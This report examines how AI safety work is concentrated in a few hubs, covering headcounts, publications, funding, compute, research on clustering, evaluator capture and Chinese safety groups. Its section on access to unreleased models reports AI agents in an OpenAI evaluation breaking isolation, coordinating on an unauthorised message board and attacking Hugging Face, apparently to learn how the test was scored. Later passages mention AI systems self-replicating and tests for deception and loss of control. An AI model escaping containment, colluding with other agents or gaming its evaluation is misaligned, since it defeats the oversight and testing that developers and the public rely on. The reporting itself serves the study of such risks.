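# Geographic concentration of AI safety work and its effect on safety outcomes

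## Where AI safety work is done and how location could affect outcomes

AI safety work is technical research, model testing and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers study how to train a system to do what its designers intend, how to notice when it does not, and how to stop people from using it to make weapons or break into computer networks. Policy staff draft rules and advise governments. The field is small, and most of the organisations devoted to it are based in the San Francisco Bay Area, London or Washington. A hub is a city or region with a dense cluster of organisations and people who work on AI safety.

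Some people in the field think this concentration is an advantage because researchers work close to the companies whose products they worry about. Others think it is a weakness because a small group with a shared background may overlook problems, a change of government in one country could damage the whole effort, and most countries have no experts of their own who can judge what the companies tell them.

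Those companies are the frontier developers, or frontier labs, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, while Google DeepMind is based in London and owned by a Californian company. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Training and running such models takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. The leading American developers mostly keep their parameters private and sell access to their models over the internet, so outsiders can examine only what the company allows. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish the parameters, and anyone with enough compute can run and test these open-weight models.

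An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluations are most useful before release, when testers need pre-deployment access, the developer's permission to test a model that the public cannot yet use. Since 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI and advise the state. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These institutes differ considerably in funding and powers.

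### People and organisations

Nobody appears to have published a census of AI safety researchers by country. The closest equivalent may be a private dataset. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, written by a contractor on the project, reports that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, paid for a large collection of data on the field and owns the result. The available proxies for where researchers work give differing results.

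AI safety work looks most concentrated when measured by staff at organisations that describe themselves as working on it. Rough counts from September 2025, based on organisations' websites and a fair amount of guesswork, come to about 1,100 full-time posts worldwide, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Among the larger technical employers, UK AISI (50 posts) and Google DeepMind (30) are in London, while Anthropic (40), the testing organisation METR (31) and Goodfire (29), a company that studies the inner workings of models, are in the Bay Area. These five hold nearly three in ten of the technical posts. The figures for companies are the least certain, though no one puts them high. In a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic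 flight. The counts also leave out academics who work on safety outside safety organisations, and probably miss much of the work at Chinese institutes.

Organisations are a little more scattered. Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations*, an unofficial online directory, lists 117 of them in 16 countries. Its quality is uneven. For example, the compilers included one French company at a user's request and note that they could not confirm its safety mission. The directory also counts a two-person charity the same as a government institute, so it gives little information about where the work happens.

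Published research spreads much further. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to pick out safety-related articles from a very large collection of academic papers and then sorted them by the countries of the authors' institutions. The leading countries in ETO's *AI safety* are these:

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
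|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 39.8 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 50.9 |

On this measure Germany publishes slightly more than Britain, and the United States and Britain together account for at most a quarter of the total. Within the United States, the work is not especially concentrated in California. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has the most articles of any institution, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588. Stanford and Berkeley, in the Bay Area, have 445 and 412, and no university in London or Washington is in the top ten.

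These figures have several limitations. ETO deliberately defines safety broadly, including security and related concerns, so many of the papers don't address the catastrophic risks that the organisations in Berkeley and London work on. The classifier also makes mistakes. The collection covers only articles with English titles and abstracts, which lowers China's count. Some articles don't record where their authors work, which lowers the count for every country. The method also changed between editions. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, found that 30% of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, had an American author. The newer edition has fewer American articles, even though it drops 2018, a year with few articles, and adds 2024. Real output cannot explain that decrease, so the fall from 30% to 21% is not evidence of American decline.

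The earlier edition also gives figures for the most-cited 10% of articles each year, of which 44% had American authors, 18% Chinese and 17% European. The American share is larger among these articles than among all articles, while the European share is about the same in both.

A related series shows how much such counts can vary from year to year. *China closes the AI model gap*, a CIW newsletter article that draws on Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports that China's count of "responsible AI" papers at selected conferences rose from 322 in 2024 to 812 in 2025, while the US count fell from 788 to 394. CIW calls this a structural shift, but a halving of the US count in one year, in a growing field, looks at least as much like a change in which papers were counted. The United States still leads over 2019 to 2025 as a whole.

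How concentrated the field is depends heavily on what counts as AI safety work. Full-time work on catastrophic risk at dedicated organisations is tightly clustered in the hubs, while academic work on making AI systems reliable and secure is done wherever there are strong computer science departments.

### Money, models, compute and law

Five things can be concentrated in a few places: people, money, models, compute and legal power. Each is distributed differently geographically.

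The fullest public list of donors is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund updated on 1 November 2026 from public records, job advertisements and some private communication. Its 2025 figures total about $566 million, with some double counting where one funder passes money to another. Coefficient Giving, the American foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million of that, or 72%. The expected total for 2026 is near $1.85 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient, but Coefficient's figure covers catastrophic risks in general and so overstates its giving to AI safety. The field's dependence on one source for most of its philanthropic money has little to do with geography, since it would remain even if every grantee moved to another continent.

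Manifund does not break the grants down by the recipient's country, so this list does not show what share stays in the hubs. Some funders' decisions appear to favor the hubs. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, restricts its $5 million safety fund to applicants in the United States and Britain. The OpenAI Foundation is hiring for 15 roles, all in San Francisco. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field and gives them small grants, moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. Some support goes the other way. The chipmaker Nvidia promised British safety and security research $250 million in compute over five years. A Berlin foundation, Global Technology Risk, launched a €50 million fund with no geographic focus. The British and Swedish Astralis Foundation, which aims to give about $100 million in 2026, concentrates on Europe and on Asia, including China.

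Philanthropic funding for AI safety is tiny compared with commercial investment in AI. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, including $218 billion in California, and $12.4 billion in China, according to AI Index figures reported by The Next Web (2026). The American total is about 500 times the philanthropic funding on Manifund's list, although this comparison leaves out what companies themselves spend on safety.

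Notable AI models come from a small number of countries. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. A model counts as "notable" if the research group Epoch AI has entered it in its database, which is a looser standard than being at the frontier. Year-to-year comparisons need care because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to the database, so last year's published total is probably too low a baseline. The Next Web wrote that China's count had doubled from 15, while Stanford HAI states that releases fell in every major region.

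For compute there are several estimates, and they agree on the main point.

- Epoch AI compiled a list of large chip clusters and found about three-quarters of their performance in the United States in May 2025 and 15% in China. Germany, Japan and France, long strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.
- Epoch AI, in *Geopolitics of AI*, used customs records to follow the chips themselves. By this method, published in October 2026, 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes.
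- MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's briefing, gives the European Union less than 5%. It relies on Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve for its data, so it adds little independent support for the other two.

The Chinese share is the least certain, because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese compute. Ownership also doesn't show where chips are located, because a company with its headquarters in one country may build data centres in another (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*). Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to an Epoch AI dataset, but some of those chips are abroad.

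Governments can regulate AI companies that operate in their territory or sell in their markets. American authorities can give orders to companies on American soil, whether or not they choose to. In 2025, according to the policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the federal government moved towards deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills. Power over the Bay Area companies is therefore split between the federal and state governments. The European Union's AI Act also covers these companies because it applies to firms that offer their models on the European market, wherever they are headquartered. China regulates its own developers.

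These maps match only in part. The Bay Area has the developers, the investors and many of the safety researchers, but the largest AI data centre in the world is in Tennessee. London has researchers, a well-staffed government institute and one frontier developer, but little of the world's compute. Brussels has a law that binds the developers but has less than a twentieth of the chips. China has models, chips and a large body of published safety research, but barely appears on Manifund's list of donors. Most other countries have little of any of the five. They include the middle powers, states with significant resources and influence but no independent position at the AI frontier. *Capability club*, an opinion piece from the European Council on Foreign Relations, counts the EU, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and Australia among them.

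Safety researchers, chips and influence over developers can be in different countries, which matters for any proposal to spread AI safety work. Sending twenty researchers to a country adds to its workforce but gives it no chips and no say over any developer. A country with a large market may be able to impose conditions on developers even if it employs no specialists who could check whether those conditions are met.

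### When location matters

Uneven distribution does not prove that anything is wrong. Film-making and watchmaking cluster too. Location matters to safety only if moving capacity, or adding it somewhere new, changes at least one of these:

1. research results, meaning what researchers find out, how soon, and on which problems;
2. developers' decisions, such as delaying a release or repairing a flaw;
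3. what states can require of developers;
4. what states will agree to with one another;
5. the handling of incidents, from detecting one to containing it.

Activity alone does not pass this test. Suppose a government opens a safety institute whose staff publish thirty papers a year. If researchers in Berkeley would have published much the same findings at about the same time, the institute has changed nothing under the first heading. It may still pass under the third if its staff can now advise the country's regulator on what to demand. That would be a gain in state capacity, meaning a government's ability to understand, test, regulate and respond. State capacity depends on staff, money, access and legal power together.

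The five outcomes could also move in different directions. Moving every good researcher to San Francisco might speed up research and improve the advice developers get, while leaving other governments less able to write rules and less willing to sign agreements that American experts had drafted.

The test also requires knowing what would have happened without the move or the new institute, and evidence on this is thin by nature. There is no second world in which safety researchers settled in Toronto or Singapore to use for comparison. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since safety organisations opened in the Bay Area largely because the developers were already there. If researchers in the hubs have more influence on companies, that may be because they are nearby, or because the most capable and best-connected people moved there. The outcome of greatest interest, a catastrophe that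 did not happen, leaves no record. The evidence on whether location matters is therefore indirect, and there are four kinds.

The most rigorous evidence comes from studies of other sciences. Economists have long measured agglomeration effects, the gains in output that people get from working near many others in the same field, and bibliometric work can show whether people in different countries study different things. *Whose fairness?* (2026), from the neighbouring field of research on bias in AI systems, counts 337 papers with a first author in the United States, 51 in China and 47 in Britain, and reports that the mix of topics differed by country more than chance would explain. The association was modest (a Cramér's V of 0.231, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one). This supports the idea that where researchers work is related to what they study, but it cannot show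 that a wider spread of countries would have produced better findings. The larger doubt is whether results from other sciences apply to AI safety, where a few private companies control the systems being studied.

Natural experiments, events that shift people or rules for reasons unrelated to the outcome, allow before-and-after comparisons, but clean ones are rare. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). That decline might in time show what happens when fewer people can or want to join the hubs, but it covers all of AI, and much else changed over the same years. The effect of BlueDot's move to San Francisco in 2026 is also hard to isolate. That year it also began making grants at scale and grew from 6 to 20 staff within six months, so a rise in its influence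 could come from any of these changes.

Case records describe what a particular group did and what followed. For example, a safety team reports a vulnerability and the developer fixes it, or a regulator consults an institute before writing a rule. These records are the closest evidence to the outcomes in the test, but they are also the easiest to read too much into, because the groups involved usually write them and have reason to claim credit. A record shows a group's influence only if the company or regulator would not have done the same thing anyway.

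Simple models are useful where data are lacking, mainly because they show which assumption a disagreement depends on. Suppose a funder is deciding whether to support a researcher in her home country. Let *h* be the value of her work in a hub, *a* its value at home, and *p* the probability that without the grant she would move to a hub and work on safety there. If she would otherwise leave the field, the expected gain from the grant is *a* − *ph*. If her work at home is worth 60% of what it would be in a hub, the grant is a loss when *p* is 0.8 and a clear gain when *p* is 0.2. The funder still has to ask whether the same money would do more good if it went to someone already in Berkeley. But two people who agree about the benefits of hubs can disagree about the grant because they have different values of *p* in mind, for example if one imagines a researcher with a visa and a job offer and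 the other imagines someone who would never have moved.

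## What closeness to frontier labs and compute adds

Whether it is worth paying a researcher to stay at home depends on how much more valuable her work would be in a hub. People who favour concentration give three reasons to expect a large difference. Researchers in a hub exchange ideas with more colleagues, they are more likely to get access to unreleased models and large amounts of compute, and developers are more likely to hire them, trust them and take their advice. Economists have studied the exchange of ideas in other fields for decades, but there are only a few recent cases to draw on for access and influence.

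### Exchange among peers

The best-known estimate of the gain comes from patents. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2019) used all US patents filed between 1971 and 2007 and later granted to follow the most prolific tenth of inventors from year to year. The published version, Moretti (2021), covers 109,846 of these inventors. He defined a cluster as the inventors in one field, in one city, in one year, and tested whether the same inventor produced more patents when her cluster was larger. Comparing inventors with themselves removes the most obvious distortion, that talented people tend to move to places like Silicon Valley.

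The result is an elasticity, the percentage change in output that goes with a 1% change in cluster size, and the main published figure is 0.0676. If an inventor's cluster changes in size from *S*₁ to *S*₂, her output changes by a factor of (*S*₂/*S*₁)^0.0676. An inventor who moves from a city with 1% of her field to one with 10% therefore produces about 17% more patents. Doubling the cluster adds less than 5%. If AI safety research worked the same way, a researcher who stayed in the smaller city would produce about 86% of what she would in the hub. That is a much smaller loss than in the funder's example, where her work at home was worth 60% as much.

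This correlation may not be causal, because an inventor may move to a big cluster just as her career is taking off, or a local subsidy may both attract inventors and pay for patents. To address this, Moretti tracked inventors before and after they moved, and found that the extra patents came after the move. He also used the growth of local firms' laboratories in other cities as an instrument, meaning a variable that should affect an inventor's output only by changing the size of her cluster. Finally, he studied Rochester, New York, where Kodak employed more than half of all inventors in 1996. Digital photography then destroyed Kodak's main business, and by 2007 the city's cluster had shrunk by 49% relative to other cities. Over the same years, Rochester inventors outside both Kodak and photography became about 21% less productive than comparable inventors elsewhere.

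At an elasticity of 0.0676, the 49% fall in Rochester's cluster size should have cut output by about 4.5%, but output fell by more than four times that. Either losing a dominant employer does far more harm than an ordinary change in cluster size, or something else was also reducing output there.

The other two answers failed when Wiebe (2026) checked the code. His comment appeared in July 2026 in the American Economic Review, which had published Moretti's paper. Wiebe found that the before-and-after comparison did not use the change in cluster size that a move brings, and when he corrected this, he found no effect. The instrument had a coding error. Moretti's program did not sort the data by city, so it sometimes subtracted one city's numbers from another's instead of comparing each city with itself over time. With that fixed, the estimate is no longer statistically significant. A null result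 does not prove that clusters have no effect, and Wiebe notes that errors in the record of who moved could hide a real one.

In the appendix, Wiebe also reversed Moretti's finding that inventors in larger clusters produce better patents. Moretti had added 0.00001 to the citation counts to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, which gave enormous weight to whether a patent had any citations at all. With a more suitable method, patents from larger clusters have fewer citations each, possibly because firms there file weak patents to use in lawsuits. The appendix also gives a slightly lower elasticity, 0.0588, from a cleaned sample, which would reduce the 17% in the example to between 14% and 15%.

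Wiebe writes in *Moretti replication published in AER* that Coefficient Giving hired him to extend Moretti's study because the foundation's housing grants relied on it as their main evidence on technology clusters. He advises readers not to change their views much because of it. Inventors in bigger clusters do produce more patents, but nobody knows how much of the difference the clusters cause, so the 17% is plausible but not established. It could also be too low for the largest hubs, because another of Wiebe's corrections makes the elasticity much bigger in large clusters than in small ones.

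Distance within a team is a separate matter from the size of the surrounding cluster. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compared teams based in one city with teams spread over two or more, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. It measured breakthroughs with a disruption score from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work, and low if later papers cite both. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, and the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017.

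The share of papers with a positive score fell from 28% for teams in one city to 22% for teams more than 600 km apart, and the share of patents fell from 67% to 55%. Most of that gap reflects differences in who works remotely and on what. After Lin and her co-authors controlled for field, period, team size, experience and the individual authors, the share fell from 20.4% to 19.5% for papers and from 58.2% to 56.5% for patents, a relative drop of 3% to 4%. However, distant teams' papers got more citations in their first five years.

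The larger difference was in who helped to conceive the research. Lin and colleagues used the contribution statements that journals attach to papers, and found that the same scientist helped to conceive the research in 63% of cases when working with people in the same city and 51% when working remotely. Junior researchers lost the most from working remotely. In local teams, the chance that two co-authors conceived the research together was about 34%, whatever the gap in their citation counts. In remote teams, it fell from 33% for equals to 23% for the most unequal pairs. These are good reasons to put a team in one place, but they do not show which city to choose, because a team that works together in Toronto has the same advantage as one in Berkeley.

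Two studies of researchers who suddenly lost colleagues test more directly whether being in the same place matters. Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, used the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars, with data on the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. Between 13% and 18% of them lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, with some departments losing many people and others none. The scientists who stayed in the worst-hit departments did not fall behind those in other departments, though they should have if nearby colleagues made them more productive. Losing a co-author of average quality did cut a scientist's output, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, and many of these co-authors worked at other universities.

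The deaths of prominent scientists had a similar effect. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 academic stars who died prematurely and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. The working-paper version concludes that the benefits of a star to other researchers are limited more by differences in research topic than by physical distance. Stars may also keep others out of their fields. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that outsiders published markedly more in a field after its star had died, and drew on a different literature. This bears on whether a dense cluster develops shared blind spots.

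The patent and university results may both be right for the people they cover. Professors publish their work, so a physicist in the 1930s could follow a distant colleague's research by post. Inventors in companies keep much of what they know to themselves, and people nearby are more likely to learn it. AI safety includes both kinds of work. University and non-profit groups publish most of their results, while safety teams at AI developers know things about unreleased systems that they do not publish.

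The benefit of working in a hub also depends on career stage. In another version of his study, also called *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of local faculty is very important for PhD students, who do not yet have a network elsewhere, but not for professors. Lin and colleagues' result on junior researchers is consistent with this. If the pattern holds for AI safety, a newcomer gains a good deal from a year or two in a hub, while an established researcher with collaborators abroad loses little by leaving one. Most people in a young field are newcomers, so the case for hubs is stronger now than it might be in twenty years.

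Counts of papers and patents miss some of what people value about a hub. In a 2020 forum post, *Location Discussion Takeaways*, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation in Berkeley, argued for staying in the Bay Area. The employee and a colleague had each worked at four organisations in the community, which would have been hard in a city with only one. The colleague thought it very unlikely that he would have relaunched LessWrong, a discussion forum important to the field, if he had not known a particular person socially. The employee suspected there were other such stories but was confident enough to share only this one. New organisations may be the most valuable thing a hub produces, and none of the studies above counts them.

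### Access to unreleased models and compute

Safety researchers can exchange ideas with peers in a cluster anywhere, but the argument for locating the cluster near a frontier lab is that people there can access things the public cannot.

Access to compute is a weak argument for working near frontier labs. Researchers use chips over a network, so living in Berkeley does not help them get more. They need a grant, a cloud account or an employer with chips. AI developers have by far the most chips to offer, and a job at one usually means moving to San Francisco or London. But a funder can buy compute for researchers in Warsaw or Nairobi where they already live.

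For unreleased models, the developer has to agree to each kind of access. It can let outsiders send questions to the model, give them a version without safeguards, show them the model's written reasoning, or share its records of how the model behaved inside the company. Each step exposes more commercial secrets and requires more trust.

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, shows what the deeper kinds of access make possible. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to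 be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers.

An outsider could hardly have established this without OpenAI's cooperation. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, and disclosed it on 16 July, but it was OpenAI that found, four days later, that its own agents were probably responsible. An investigator also needs the agents' messages and reasoning to explain their behavior. It is much less clear how much METR's location in Berkeley mattered. METR had tested OpenAI's models for years, and a team in London or Montreal with the same record might have had the same access. Closeness did not bring an early warning either, since the first public account came from Hugging Face.

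Pledges to embed evaluators inside AI companies would make physical presence more important. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His first proposal was that independent evaluators should work inside the companies, and he committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment. Reports of the pledges don't specify the most important details, including who chooses the evaluators, what they may see and whether they can publish without permission.

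If embedded evaluators have to sit with the developer's staff, they will need to live near its office, which for both companies is mainly in San Francisco. But a government institute or university anywhere could send someone for a year, much as banking supervisors work inside the banks they oversee while answering to an authority elsewhere. Sending staff would cost far less than moving an institution, and the staff would bring home what they learned, subject to confidentiality rules.

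In May 2024 the British government announced that its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) would open an office in San Francisco to recruit from the Bay Area and work more closely with the developers there. A month later, Anthropic said it had given the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then its newest model, to test before release. The institute had already secured that access from London through its funding, skilled staff and government backing, so the new office is more likely to help with recruitment and working relationships than with access to models.

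### Influence on developers

Influence is harder to document than access, because it happens in conversations and companies rarely explain whose argument persuaded them. People who emphasize influence describe three routes. Developers hire from the hub, so safety researchers are inside the company when it makes decisions. Developers also trust people they have worked with. And someone who meets a lab's engineers every week hears about problems early enough to raise concerns.

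Hiring is the easiest benefit of closeness to confirm, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the largest employers of technical safety researchers. These researchers could influence what the companies do, but their managers decide what happens to their work, which limits their ability to stop the company from doing something unsafe.

Trust probably helps explain why OpenAI let METR examine an embarrassing failure. It is harder to tell whether an outside group then changed any decision the company would otherwise have made. For example, OpenAI made its evaluator pledge right after a rival had publicly made the same one, which looks like competition. Yet safety researchers, some of them friends or former colleagues of the people who made the pledges, had been calling for independent access for years. The public record does not show whether their arguments mattered a great deal or hardly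 at all.

The influence that comes from being near frontier labs helps only some kinds of work. A person trying to persuade a developer to delay a release gains from being in San Francisco. A mathematician working on the theory of how AI systems pursue goals, or a team that studies open-weight models, gains little from being there. Someone advising the Japanese government should probably be in Tokyo.

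### The argument over new hubs

People in the field have argued for years, mostly on public forums, about whether to build hubs in more cities. In the most concrete version, a hub is a shared office that houses local researchers, remote staff of organisations based elsewhere and new groups as they start. Candidates include Seattle, Los Angeles, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal, which have many technology workers but little AI safety work. Supporters of more hubs themselves list four arguments against them:

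1. Setting one up takes a lot of time from capable people, who could be doing something more valuable.
2. A city needs a shared office to attract people, but it is hard to justify an office before there are people to use it.
3. Offices are expensive.
4. A new hub may draw people away from the Bay Area, London or Washington, and the loss could outweigh the help it gives to those who cannot move.

Cost is the weakest of these objections, since few people think AI safety's main shortage is money. The problem of starting from nothing is real but depends on the city. Boston already had researchers and active student groups before anyone opened an office for them, and a funder can wait for a similar group to form elsewhere. The objection about capable people is harder to answer, because the field has few people who can build an institution from scratch, and they could probably also run a research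 group in London. Choosing a local founder who would not move anyway takes much less away from other work than sending an organiser from Berkeley.

Agglomeration is the most important of the four. Supporters reply that a new hub mostly serves people who would never have moved, especially mid-career professionals with children, mortgages and working partners. A twenty-three-year-old can go to Berkeley for a fellowship, but a senior security engineer in Denver may not even apply. By the funder's formula, if work at home is worth 86% of work in a hub, as the patent elasticity implies for a city a tenth as large, one recruit who would otherwise have stayed out of the field makes up for the output lost when about six people stay home instead of moving. If work at home is worth only 60%, one recruit makes up for the loss from one and a half people. Including the effect on colleagues doesn't change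 these ratios, because under the same elasticity a newcomer raises other people's output by about 7% of her own in both small and large cities.

The calculation leaves out access and influence, so it suits people whose work does not depend on a developer. It also assumes that the new hub lasts. *Location Discussion Takeaways* reports that its author and housemates went through everyone they knew in the community and found five people who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire, one of the places it was considering in 2020. The author estimated that the Bay Area community had at least 400 people. The post recommends keeping the Bay as the main hub while paying more attention to secondary ones such as Prague, which is easier for EU citizens to move to than the United States. Supporters of more hubs mostly want something close to this, and few want to break up the Bay Area cluster.

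Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether existing organisations should leave the Bay Area with where new ones should open. Moving existing organisations would break up working relationships that took years to form, and no single organisation gains by leaving first. Opening a new organisation in another city is much less disruptive, but its founder still gives up being near most funders and potential staff. The first few organisations in a new hub therefore face a disadvantage that later ones do not.

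### The risk of capture

The main objection to closeness is capture, the tendency of people who are supposed to judge a company to start seeing things its way because they depend on it. The term comes from studies of regulators who end up serving the industries they regulate. In AI safety, a tester at a small non-profit may hope for a much better-paid job at the lab whose model she is testing. Her employer can see the next model only with the lab's permission, which the lab can withdraw. She may also share a house, a social circle or a partner with people who work there.

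The features that make a hub useful also make capture more likely. People who can easily move between organisations have a reason not to offend a future employer. *Location Discussion Takeaways* recounts several attempts to map the social and professional ties in the Bay Area community, which always ended with everyone linked in a single network. That community was wider than AI safety, and the post does not count ties to the developers. Embedded evaluators would be under the most pressure, since they would eat lunch every day with the people whose work they assess.

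An evaluator can be captured even if she reports every finding accurately. After a year inside a lab, she may come to see a risk as normal because everyone around her does. She may also decide not to push for a test that the company would find awkward.

Defenders of closeness reply that an evaluator with no access is independent but has little to judge. They can point to METR's report, which described a serious failure at OpenAI in damaging detail. But the report is weak evidence that evaluators with access stay independent, because the attack was already public and OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Stronger evidence would be an evaluator publishing a finding that the company wanted to keep quiet.

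They can also argue that dependence has more to do with money, jobs and permission than with distance. A tester in Paris who needs a lab's approval for every model is as dependent as one in Berkeley. The Bay Area even offers some protection because, as one person quoted in the 2020 post observed, someone who falls out with one company can find other well-paid work without leaving her friends. A critic would have more to lose in a city with a single AI employer.

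This reply is convincing about money and permission. Contracts can guarantee the right to publish, funders other than the labs can pay the evaluators, and rules can bar evaluators from joining a company for some time after assessing it. These safeguards work in any city, but friendship and shared assumptions do depend on place, and contracts do little about them. Nobody has measured how much they distort evaluators' judgement, so it would be a mistake either to dismiss the risk or to treat it as a reason to keep evaluators out of the labs. Rotation would help with both access and independence. An evaluator on a one-year posting from Ottawa or Seoul could see what a Berkeley evaluator sees, and would have a job and friends to go back to if the company disliked her report.

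## Safety work beside China's frontier developers

If safety researchers learn more and have more influence near the companies whose models they study, some of them should be in China, because working in Berkeley doesn't put them near Chinese developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba are headquartered in Hangzhou, Tencent in Shenzhen, and ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in Beijing. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of the national-security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with "formidable capabilities" in coding, reasoning and the tasks that AI agents carry out.

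China's AI safety groups are mostly in Beijing and Shanghai. None of the main ones has its headquarters in Hangzhou or Shenzhen, although Hangzhou is about an hour from Shanghai by train.

### Who does the work

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, is the closest Chinese equivalent to the non-profits of Berkeley and London. It tests models, advises companies and officials, and explains Chinese policy to foreigners in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Its main testing project is the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Results for the first quarter of 2026 showed that safeguards against misuse were improving, but that safety against loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, had stagnated. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold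 and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the tests may explain some of the increase, since it coincided with the new version.

Concordia is also involved in international work through Kwan Yee Ng, a staff member who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by experts from many countries.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, trains models and tests them. In July 2025 it published a risk-management framework with Concordia AI, along with tests of recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The framework has "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people,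 and the testers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory's director now chairs a new Chinese standards group on AI safety, according to Concordia's *AI Safety in China #26*. This role could matter more than the test results, because a standard can apply to every developer in the country.

Universities produce most of China's AI safety papers, and only a small part of the country's output addresses severe risks. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety, or about 180 a year, and traced a substantial share of them to 11 research groups. The Emerging Technology Observatory's broader count averages more than 1,100 Chinese safety articles a year.

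One of the most discussed university results came from Fudan University in Shanghai, where a team reported in March 2025 that 11 of the 32 AI systems it tested could set up a working copy of themselves without human help. The systems had access to their own files, so the result does not show that they could break out of a company's servers, which would be much harder.

The Chinese government's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit (AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). Its Chinese name means "research network", which describes it better than "association" because it links existing institutions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that the international network of safety institutes initially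 left China out, and describes the new body as an attempt to join. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its creation pivotal but expect it to face substantial challenges at home.

CnAISDA has mostly held meetings. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. A year later it organised a closed-door session at the conference on evaluation, standards and critical infrastructure, described in Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has its own technical staff, who test models before release.

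State-affiliated research bodies do more testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) invites Chinese companies to register for its safety assessments, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* covers the first batch of 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a major state-affiliated think tank's tests of coding models, which found that most of the models had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank accepts that people could lose control of advanced AI but gives the problem medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely in the near term.

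Reliable headcounts for these groups are hard to find, partly because many Chinese researchers work on safety alongside other topics. Western directories certainly undercount the field in China, but nobody knows whether a hundred or several hundred researchers there work full-time on severe risks.

### What Chinese developers disclose

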